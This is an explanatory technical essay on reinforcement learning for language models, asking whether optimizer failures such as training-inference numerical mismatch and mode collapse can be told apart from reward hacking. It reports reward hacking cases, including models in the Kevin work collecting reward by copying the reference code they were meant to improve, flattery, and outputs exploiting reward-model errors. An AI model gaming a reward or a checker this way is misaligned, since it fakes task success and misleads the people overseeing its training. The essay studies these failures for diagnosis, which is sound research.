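# Why optimizer pathologies and proxy exploitation are hard to separate in training

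## Two ways training goes wrong, and three senses in which they could be separate

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its actions numerical scores and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, hoping to make their answers more accurate, more helpful or safer. This training can fail in two ways that the field mostly treats as separate subjects. In an *optimizer pathology*, the training procedure itself does not work, and the score stalls or collapses because the update steps are too large, the arithmetic is faulty or the update rule does not match the goal. In *proxy exploitation*, better known as reward hacking, the procedure works and the score rises, but the score is only a substitute for what the designers wanted, and the outcome they wanted stalls or gets worse.

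In the invented training run below, a chatbot trains against a learned model of human approval. The third column, KL divergence, measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting model.

| Update | Average score | KL divergence | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | varied, ordinary prose |
| 300 | 0.62 | 4 | varied, somewhat longer |
| 340 | 0.70 | 15 | the same few soothing phrases, many times over |
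| 420 | 0.20 | 20 | one phrase, up to the length limit |

The table doesn't rule out either of two explanations. The first is that the score is at fault: the approval model overrates soothing phrases, training had amplified them by update 340, and the later crash was an aftereffect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, supports this reading by listing repetitive output among the forms of reward hacking. The second is that the optimizer is at fault, which would fit the jump in KL divergence within forty updates. In that case, a bad step changed the model a lot, the changed model happened to produce text that the approval model liked, and the next steps changed it further.

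### Inside the training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to every possible response, token by token. The model is then called a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Much recent work trains the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on teaching models to solve math problems. GRPO repeats four steps.

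1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64.
2. A scorer gives response $i$ a number $r_i$, the *proxy reward*. The scorer may be a reward model learned from human comparisons, a rule such as a check of the final answer, or another language model acting as judge.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an *advantage*, the weight that the response will carry in the update:

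$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. The optimizer changes the model's parameters so that the tokens of responses with positive advantage become more probable and those with negative advantage less. It does so by climbing a *surrogate*: each token's advantage times the ratio of its new probability to the probability it had when the policy wrote it. Clipping cuts the gradient off once that ratio has moved too far from 1 in the favoured direction.

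The third step depends only on how rewards compare within the group. If 32 of 64 responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one response succeeds, its advantage is about 7.9, and each of the 63 failures gets about −0.13. If all 64 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, even if every answer was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a scoring rule can therefore deprive the update of signal simply by giving most of a group the same score.

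Most designers do not want the highest reward at any price, because a policy that wanders far from ordinary text may wander to where the scorer is unreliable. So they write down a *penalized objective*:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[\tilde r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

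Here $\tilde r$ is the proxy reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. If the policy is a hundred times as likely as the reference model to write a response, that response contributes log 100, about 4.6, to the average. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes distance from the reference model (DeepSeekMath used 0.04). The policy that maximizes $J$ generally spreads its probability over multiple responses.

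Engineers also watch *entropy*, which measures how random the policy's choices are. At a point $s$ in a response, it is $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, summed over the possible next tokens $a$. Entropy is about 2.1 when the model gives eight tokens equal probability, and about 0.06 when it puts 99% on one token and 1% on another. *Entropy collapse* is a fall to the point where the policy samples almost no alternatives. In *mode collapse*, a related condition, the policy gives one or a few kinds of response where many would do. Both can occur without a large KL divergence. A policy that used to give eight responses equal probability and now always gives one of them has lost all its variety at a KL divergence of only 2.1. Engineers usually also track the *gradient norm*, the size of the gradient, and read sudden spikes in it as a sign of instability.

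### A chain of stand-ins

Between what the designers want and what changes in the machine lies a series of substitutes:

intention → proxy reward → penalized objective → surrogate loss → gradient estimate → parameter update

Each stands in for the one before it, and an error can enter at every arrow.

The proxy reward can differ from what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines this error as a *proxy gap*, $r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$, where $\tilde r$ is the proxy reward and $r^*$ is the *true reward*, a score for what the designers want. Nobody has a computable version of $r^*$, so experimenters use a more trusted scorer, the *gold reward*, in its place. Automatic checkers do not close the gap. In work on *Kevin* (2025), a model that writes programs for graphics processors, smaller models collected reward by copying the reference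 implementation that they were supposed to replace with something faster.

The penalized objective also differs from the proxy reward. When $\beta$ is large, an optimizer that works well will steer the model away from high-scoring responses that are too far from the reference model, and someone who looks only at the score will think that training has stalled.

The surrogate loss works token by token, although the reward belongs to the whole response. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) derives this loss as a first-order approximation of the expected reward. The approximation holds only while the policy stays close to the version that wrote the samples and the software that generates text agrees with the software that trains the model. The KL penalty introduces a subtler error. GRPO places an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence in the loss, but *A Comedy of Estimators*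 (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected gradient of this estimate is not the gradient of the KL divergence, so GRPO does not optimize its stated objective. When another popular estimator is placed in the loss, the expected gradient of the penalty is exactly zero, so the penalty only adds noise. Training with that estimator became unstable at several values of $\beta$. GRPO's estimator also gives a biased gradient but trained stably, so this kind of bias does not always destabilize training.

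The gradient estimate comes from a finite sample, with the quirks of the group already described. The last arrow also involves a substitution, because large training systems use one engine to generate text and another to compute updates. The same parameters give slightly different probabilities in each engine, so *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) treats the two as holding different policies. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) removes this difference with VeXact, a text generator whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. The paper compares VeXact with a standard generator on a 30-billion-parameter model, using the same reward function in both runs. With the standard generator, reward on the training problems rose to 0.574 and then, after step 280, fell to 0.255, while accuracy on a separate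 set of competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, reward rose to 0.753 and accuracy to 0.534.

The two-category picture divides this chain just after the proxy reward, attributing errors before that point to the reward and errors after it to the optimizer. This is a natural division, but errors on either side can look much alike. On a smaller model, the same researchers checked whether updates moved each token's probability in the direction of its advantage's sign. In the first ten steps, 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way, while with VeXact none did. The researchers explain that the optimizer was exploiting numerical artifacts in the trainer, so gains there did not carry over to the engine that produces the text. This is the pattern of reward hacking, in which a proxy improves while the thing it stands for does not, but here it arose well after the proxy reward.

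Exploiting a numerical mismatch still differs from exploiting a reward. Engineers can make the generator agree with the trainer bit for bit, but no one can build a reward that matches human intentions exactly. A numerical artifact also has no meaning that could carry over to other tasks, as a habit of flattery or of cheating on tests might. So the two kinds of problem differ in how completely they can be fixed, even if both involve exploitation.

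### Why people draw the line

The usual test compares the proxy reward with the true reward over training. A run counts as proxy exploitation if the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, and as optimizer failure if both fall. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the first pattern a scissor curve and reports it in models that handle images as well as text. One behaviour it documents is convergence on a high-scoring template regardless of the input, which would look like ordinary mode collapse on many dashboards.

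The distinction matters to people who run training because the remedies differ. A team that mistakes a numerical fault for reward hacking may spend weeks on new preference data, only for the next run to crash in the same place. If it mistakes reward hacking for a numerical fault, it will stabilize the optimizer, and the policy will optimize the wrong objective more steadily. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed runs, covers collapse and reward-driven failures in separate chapters and includes a table of symptoms. For "reward up, eval down", it recommends checking the components of the reward and auditing behaviour. For entropy that collapses and then explodes, it recommends checking the spread of rewards and the length of responses, and changing the clipping rule. Researchers' proposals divide in a similar way. Liu and colleagues describe averaging several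 reward models so that the policy cannot exploit the quirks of one, while *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch between engines as an optimization problem and fixes the resulting instability with a learning-rate schedule.

Wang and colleagues state the view behind this division most firmly. They present reward hacking "not as an algorithmic error" but as the inevitable result of reducing complex human aims to a simple score and then optimizing hard, and they add that over-optimization is not a random failure of one particular run. If they are right, a flawless optimizer would also hack the reward, perhaps faster. That part of the argument is persuasive, but the word "inevitable" is less so. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rejects it, arguing that when the proxy rises, the target can rise, stay flat or fall, depending on the data and the objective, and that one has to measure which happens.

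The survey itself also includes algorithms in its explanation. It attributes fabricated reasoning and over-optimization to gradient dynamics, in which reinforcing successful samples suppresses everything the policy did not sample, and one of its three families of remedies is controls on optimization. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook that shares its title with the statisticians' survey, also calls over-optimization unavoidable with a learned reward. But he lists errors in the reward model's form, in its estimation and in policy optimization as possible sources of the familiar symptoms, and considers it an open question which of them is responsible.

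### Separable in what sense?

Part of the disagreement comes from running together three claims, any of which might hold without the others.

The two failures are *separable by definition* if they can be defined so that no case fits both definitions. In an optimizer pathology, training does not raise the quantity that the designers set it to raise. In proxy exploitation, the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. These definitions can overlap if the quantity is the penalized objective. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.04 in the constructed run. Between updates 300 and 340, the proxy reward rises from 0.62 to 0.70, but the penalized objective falls from 0.62 − 0.04 × 4 = 0.46 to 0.70 − 0.04 × 15 = 0.10. If the true reward also fell, the run fits both definitions. Measuring optimizer failure against the proxy reward alone restores the boundary, but then optimization counts as successful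 whenever the proxy reward rises, even if a growing penalty lowers the objective.

*Separable by cause* means that each failure has its own source, so fixing one leaves the other unchanged. This can be tested by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed, as the VeXact comparison did with the text generator. Kevin shows how the causes can combine. When a weak model writes no working programs of its own, copied programs are likely to be the only responses in their group that earn reward. Dividing by the standard deviation then reinforces them disproportionately, with a weight of up to 7.9 in a group of 64. A flaw in the checker made the cheat possible, and the advantage formula and the model's weakness made it dominant. Kevin's developers first moved to a stronger base model, which changed neither the reward nor the update rule. Cheating persisted in a milder form, and they then tightened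 the checker.

*Separable by symptom* means that each failure leaves its own trace in the logs available during training. This claim matters most to a team diagnosing a live run, but it is the weakest of the three. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that the reward and KL curves together give no sign of reward hacking, because hacked and healthy runs both show rising reward and KL divergence within bounds. Wang and colleagues similarly object that KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction, so a policy can become sycophantic with very little increase in divergence.

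Faults in the optimizer can be just as hard to notice. In one set-up in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps while estimates of the KL divergence between successive policies stayed close to those of the healthy run. At other times such faults are obvious. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model for text, images and sound, traces collapses to a few tokens on which the two engines disagreed badly. During these collapses, entropy and gradient norm surged as the reward declined.

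The jump in KL divergence in the constructed run could have come from a severe numerical fault or from a policy that has found a rewarding phrase far from ordinary text. The run's owners could score the responses saved at update 340 with a gold reward to check whether quality had already fallen while the proxy was rising. To learn why, they would have to retrain from update 300 twice, once with the reward repaired and once with the optimizer repaired. Either repair might well prevent the crash.

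## Cases that separate cleanly: exploitation without training, and collapse under a correct reward

Situations in which only one of the two failures can happen give better evidence for the two-category picture than the constructed run does. If a model exploits a proxy when nobody is training it, no training procedure can have broken down. Training can also collapse under a reward that correctly checks the answer, which leaves the policy nothing to exploit.

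### Exploitation with a frozen model

In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Developers use it to get better answers without changing the model's parameters. An optimizer pathology is impossible here because the only optimization is picking the highest of $n$ scores, which a computer does without error, and extra responses can raise the winning score but never lower it.

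The true reward can still fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, $\tilde r = r^* + e$. A response can win because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so winners tend to have positive errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. But the curse by itself only makes the winning score too high. If quality and error were independent and normally distributed, the winner's quality would keep rising with $n$, just more slowly than its score. For quality to fall, responses at the top of the proxy's scale must be worse than those a little below.

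Khalaf and colleagues give a toy example with this property. They place responses on a scale from 0 to 1 by proxy reward, so that a response at 0.9 beats 90% of what the model writes, and make the true reward at position $x$ proportional to $x^{12}(1-x)$. It is close to zero over most of the scale, peaks at about 0.92 and returns to zero at the top. If $C \approx 0.029$ is the constant that scales the peak to 1, the winner's average true reward is

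$$\mathbb{E}[r^*] = \frac{n}{C\,(n+12)(n+13)}$$

Their formulas give these values:

| $n$ | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.923 | 0.68 | 1.57 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.67 | 1.84 |
| 80 | 0.988 | 0.32 | 3.39 |
| 156 | 0.994 | 0.19 | 4.06 |
| 512 | 0.998 | 0.06 | 5.24 |

Selecting from 12 responses more than triples the true reward, but selecting from 156 does no better than taking one at random, even though the proxy reward is almost perfect by then.

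The KL divergence in the last column has a simple formula. A random response is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, while the best of $n$ has density $nx^{n-1}$, so

$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 nx^{n-1}\log\!\left(nx^{n-1}\right)dx = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84, assuming that the model never writes the same response twice. In general the formula is an upper bound, as Mroueh (2024) presents it in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, show examples in which the exact divergence levels off while the formula keeps increasing. If a model has only eight equally likely responses, the divergence can never exceed log 8, about 2.1, but the formula gives 3.6 at $n = 100$.

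### Does the true reward fall in practice?

To test this on real text, Khalaf and colleagues used the reward model AlpacaRM as the gold reward. They trained much smaller proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs of responses ranked by AlpacaRM, with 25% random label noise in half of the datasets. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, all written by the same 1.4-billion-parameter model. With some proxies, the gold reward rose and then fell as $n$ grew, and this was more pronounced when the proxy was trained on noisy labels or fewer examples. The severity of hacking therefore changed with the quality of the proxy, even though the same model wrote all the responses.

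Other proxies lowered the gold reward from the start. With a few, the gold reward stalled or fell and then rose at large $n$, a pattern the researchers call reward grokking. Their main theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows for these outcomes and for steady improvement. Whether the true reward falls depends on where the proxy's errors lie on the scale.

Best-of-n can exploit a proxy that is wrong only about a small share of responses near the top. In a synthetic test with 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy agree with the true reward except in the top 5%, where better summaries received lower scores. From about $n = 50$, a softer rule that favours high scores without always taking the highest earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. Fifty random draws have a 92% chance of including at least one response from the top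 5%, so the errors affect most selections even though they affect few individual responses.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured whether the chosen response gave the correct answer, rather than using a gold reward model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated up to 512 responses per question, and an open reward model called OASST chose among them. The researchers also tried modifying the reward to penalize unusual responses. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtracted the network's prediction error from the reward.

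| Benchmark | Best accuracy at any $n$ | Accuracy at $n = 512$ | Accuracy at $n = 512$, modified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

On every benchmark, changing only the score recovered more than half of the loss. On BigBench-Hard, dropping the reward model and selecting by typicality alone did even better, at 22.1%. One response that OASST ranked first out of a thousand was a long, step-by-step solution to a laundry problem that halved the wrong person's laundry and gave 50 pounds instead of 100. The response also did not follow the required answer format, so some of the measured decline may reflect formatting rather than reasoning.

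### Collapse when the answers are checkable

For the opposite case, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, built a set of learnable problems. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model attempt each problem in a mathematics collection 40 times and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Because the model could already solve each of these problems some of the time, a sound training procedure should have brought accuracy close to 100%.

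GRPO with the usual number format, BF16, reached 73% accuracy in one software framework and 84% in another, and then collapsed. When the researchers switched both text generation and training to FP16 and kept the same problems and reward, accuracy reached about 99%.

BF16 and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits. BF16 covers a wider range of magnitudes but keeps only 7 bits for the fraction, while FP16 keeps 10. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. With steps this coarse, the order of operations can change the result. Suppose a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice, rounding after each addition. In BF16, each sum rounds back to 1. If the program first adds the two small numbers together, the result is 1.0078. In FP16, both orders give 1.0059.

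The generator and the trainer add numbers in different orders, which is one reason their probabilities disagree, a problem called *training-inference mismatch*. Most of the differences are tiny, but a few are large. In an example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the generator continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most probable next token was a colon followed by line breaks. *LongCat-Next* reports tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the generator but as low as 0.01 in the trainer, in responses where the other tokens differed by about 0.001 on average.

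This biases the update even when every reward is correct. Let $\mu$ be the policy as the generator computes it and $\pi$ the policy as the trainer computes it. The trainer needs an average over responses from $\pi$, but its samples come from $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

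If the generator gives a token probability 0.4 and the trainer gives it 0.01, the token is sampled 40 times as often as it would be under $\pi$, so its gradient gets 40 times the weight it should.

Qi and colleagues also varied the precision of each engine separately. With training still in BF16, running the generator in the much finer 32-bit format prevented the collapse but made generation almost three times slower. Before any training, the number format had little effect on the model's test scores, so FP16 did not help simply by making the model better at mathematics. The link between mismatch and collapse is strong, but how one leads to the other is less clear. In runs that collapsed, the mismatch first grew until one engine gave some tokens a probability near 1 and the other gave the same tokens a probability near 0. Qi and colleagues suspect that a bias in the optimization drives this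 growth but have not confirmed it.

### Repairing the update

One can also leave the engines as they are and correct the update by multiplying each sample's gradient by an *importance weight*, $\pi/\mu$. This removes the bias but can make the gradient very noisy, because the weight of a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each ratio in an 8,000-token response were 1.001, the product would be about 3,000. Practitioners therefore cap large weights or discard the samples that have them, which brings back some bias.

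In Qi and colleagues' test, capping the weights of individual tokens only delayed the collapse, and accuracy peaked at 82% and 88% in the two frameworks. Weighting whole responses and discarding those with extreme weights kept training stable, but accuracy rose slowly and stopped at 95%. On a separate mathematics competition, a model trained this way scored 34%, compared with 39% for one trained with FP16. The researchers attribute part of this difference to a deployment gap. Training improves the policy as the trainer computes it, but users get the policy as the generator computes it, and reweighting doesn't make the two agree.

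That ceiling may not be general. VeXact's developers used the generator, which matches the trainer exactly, as a reference for corrections to GRPO. Without any correction, a run with a standard generator fell to near-zero reward after about 1,665 steps, while the VeXact run stayed around 0.93. Capping token weights and rejecting responses with a large accumulated mismatch brought the standard generator close to the VeXact curve. However, the developers warn that the choice of thresholds is largely ad hoc without such a reference.

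A bad threshold can itself destroy a run, as Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, on school mathematics. The smallest model averaged 28.9% accuracy over five benchmarks before training and 31.0% after training without any correction. Capping token weights at 2 gave 31.4%, but capping them at 1.13 gave 8.9%, with large differences between repetitions. A correction that also raised the smallest weights gave 6.0%. The reward and the training data were the same throughout.

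Their explanation starts from an identity. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the trainer and the generator give a token, and let $\varepsilon$ be the difference between the two log-odds. Then

$$\frac{p}{q} - 1 = (1-p)\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

If the trainer's odds for a token are twice the generator's, the weight is 1.9 when $p = 0.1$ but only 1.01 when $p = 0.99$. A fixed cap therefore mostly affects tokens the model is unsure about, even when the engines disagree no more about those than about others. Yu, Zhao and colleagues tighten the cap as $p$ rises, limiting the weight to roughly $1 + 2.3(1-p)$. Their cap affected nearly as many tokens as the cap of 1.13 (3.8% against 4.3%), but training with it reached 34.8%.

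The same experiments weaken Qi and colleagues' claim that number format is the root cause. FP16 improved average accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on all three models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny numerical difference can send a token to different sub-networks in the two engines, and better precision makes this rarer but does not rule it out. *FP8-RL* (2026), a paper on low-precision training, describes one remedy, which is to record the generator's choices of sub-network and replay them in the trainer. Qi and colleagues did see clear gains from FP16 on a mixture-of-experts model, so the benefit may depend on the model and the training set-up. Yu, Zhao and colleagues' uncorrected runs also did not collapse, so mismatch can reduce accuracy somewhat without causing collapse.

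### From clean cases to ordinary runs

These experiments show that the two failures can be defined separately and that each can occur alone. Best-of-n raises the proxy reward by construction, yet accuracy falls. In the mathematics runs, the reward itself collapses, and changing the number format prevents this. But the experimenters obtained these clean cases by removing one of the two possible causes in advance. A typical run with a learned reward has both an imperfect scorer and two engines that produce different results. The VeXact paper describes the causes of collapse as "deeply entangled" and lists reward misspecification and reward hacking among them. None of these experiments measures how many ordinary failures have a single cause.

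Best-of-n also explores much less than training. It always samples from the same model. In training, each update changes the model that generates the next batch, so a small preference for a flawed response can grow. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves a policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n. Best-of-n would need about nine million responses per prompt, by the formula above, to reach the constructed run's divergence of 15.

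The owners of that run could still use best-of-n as a partial test. They could sample a few hundred responses per prompt from the starting model, select the ones the approval model rates highest, and score those with a gold reward. If the gold reward dropped as soothing phrases began to win, the approval model would be at fault regardless of what the optimizer had done. If it did not drop, the approval model might still fail on the kind of text the policy was writing by update 340. Even a clear drop would not show whether the policy had reached those phrases by following the reward or through a bad step.

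## Derivations: when mode collapse is what the objective asks for

A policy can become repetitive even when training works perfectly. The penalized objective has exactly one best policy, and under common settings that policy has very little variety, even if every reward is correct. So when the chatbot repeats the same few phrases at update 340 of the constructed run, it doesn't necessarily mean that training has broken down, though most engineers would take it as a sign of that.

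### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, both terms of the penalized objective fit under one average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\tilde r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\tilde r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The last denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values add up to some number $Z$ instead of 1. Dividing by $Z$ gives a proper distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

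$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\tilde r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the KL term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose a question, invented for illustration, has two correct answers, A and B, and the reference model strongly prefers A. With $\beta = 0.1$, each correct answer's probability is multiplied by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, before the division by $Z$.

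| | A (correct) | B (correct) | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference probability | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Probability under $\pi^*$ | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0004 |

Accuracy goes from 10% to almost 100%, but correct answer A is still nine times as likely as correct answer B. Changing $\beta$ does not change this ratio. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy is right only 23% of the time, and the ratio is still 9 to 1.

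The formula itself is well known. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use it to work out how much variety a perfectly trained policy would have. They compare two responses at a time, so that $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde r(y_1)-\tilde r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

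When rewards are equal, as they usually are for correct answers to a math problem, the exponential is 1 and the best policy keeps the reference model's odds. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if every high-reward response has high probability, so a 9 to 1 split does not qualify. But the best policy inherits this imbalance from the reference model, and training does not make it worse.

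If one answer scores 0.1 more than another, the odds shift in its favour by a factor of 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$, about 12 at DeepSeekMath's setting of 0.04, and about 22,000 at 0.01. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the factor exceeds $10^{43}$. A learned reward model can easily score two equally good answers 0.1 apart. With a weak penalty, this error is enough to remove one of the answers almost completely.

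The penalty also determines which answer the best policy prefers. Suppose B scores 1.1 and A scores 1. The two are equally likely when $\beta = 0.1/\log 9$, about 0.046. Above that value the best policy prefers A, the familiar answer, and below it the policy prefers B, which scores higher. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind in a simulation with 100 possible tokens. The formula predicted a switch at $\beta \approx 0.132$, and the trained policy's preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

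Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use the same formula to argue the opposite, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. They reason that an exponential is never zero, so every response the reference model can produce keeps some probability. The premise is correct, but a response with odds of one in $10^{43}$ will never appear in practice. A language model also gives every token a positive probability with or without a penalty, so this property cannot distinguish a varied policy from a collapsed one. The penalty does preserve variety when $\beta$ is large compared with the differences in reward. For example, at $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of 0.1 shifts the odds by only about 10%.

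### Would another divergence help?

The penalty used so far averages over the policy's own responses, which makes it a *reverse* KL divergence. The *forward* version, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference model's responses. A common intuition is that minimizing the reverse form concentrates the policy on one mode, while minimizing the forward form makes it cover all of them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) accordingly blames the reverse form for the loss of varied solutions under GRPO. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) proposes the forward form as a remedy.

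GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the intuition. It holds when the model is too simple to match its target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. A language model is flexible enough to match both humps under either divergence. They also derive the best policy under a forward penalty:

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-\tilde r(y)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so their relative odds again match those of the reference policy. For the invented question at $\beta = 0.1$, the probabilities are 0.82 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.09 for the wrong answers. The forward penalty leaves far more errors but exactly the same imbalance between A and B. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude in the published version of their paper that,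 under common settings, both forms of the penalty tend to concentrate the best policy on a single high-reward region.

The forward penalty may still be useful. *The Choice of Divergence* reports better results on mathematics and database queries, both in single-attempt accuracy and in the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts. Its method draws samples from the initial policy, which may explain the gain. If the trained policy stops writing B, its own samples no longer include B, but 1% of the initial policy's samples still do. The forward penalty could protect B during training even though it does not improve B's odds in the best policy. In GX-Chen and colleagues' tests, however, neither direction kept much variety without a further change to the reward.

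### Changing the target

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the best policy itself. In each batch, the algorithm finds the responses that score above a threshold and picks the one most probable under the reference model as an anchor $z$. Every response $y$ above the threshold then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y)=\tilde r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

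In the invented question, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B gets $1+0.1\log 9$, or about 1.22. The bonus exactly offsets the reference model's preference for A, so the best policy gives each answer a probability of almost one half. At $\beta = 0.001$, a bonus of 0.002 is enough to do this.

GX-Chen and colleagues give a second version of the algorithm, which replaces the reference probability of each good response with the anchor's. With a reverse penalty, both versions produce the same gradient. An engineer could therefore describe the same repair as a change to either the reward or the regularizer, and could not tell which description was right by measuring the resulting policy.

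The first test of MARA was to train a 3-billion-parameter model to produce a random number, either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the correct format, and anything else earned 0. Without MARA, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers, whatever the strength of the penalty. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

The second test used a 1.7-billion-parameter chatbot, trained with a learned reward model and evaluated on other prompts with a different reward model. RLOO is closely related to GRPO, and the MARA runs use modified versions of RLOO.

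| Model | Training reward | Second reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

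Ordinary training made the wording more varied but the meaning less varied, and it barely changed the number of distinct kinds of answer. A measure of wording alone would have shown no collapse. MARA with a forward penalty also scored highest with the second reward model, despite a slightly lower training reward than RLOO. That could mean a more varied policy relies less on quirks of the training reward, but the standard errors are around 0.1 and the experiment was not designed to test this.

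The results for drug discovery were modest. The researchers trained a chemical language model to generate molecules that might bind to a target protein and that a chemist could synthesize. On one task, MARA raised the number of distinct molecules scoring above 0.80 from 6,569 to 6,834. It did no better than the baseline on a broader measure of chemical variety.

MARA relies on the scorer to judge correctly which responses belong above the threshold. Its bonus is larger for responses that are rarer under the reference model. If an exploit with a reference probability of one in a billion passed the threshold, its bonus would be about 1.8 at $\beta = 0.1$, and the best policy would give it the same probability as A.

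### Narrowing along the way

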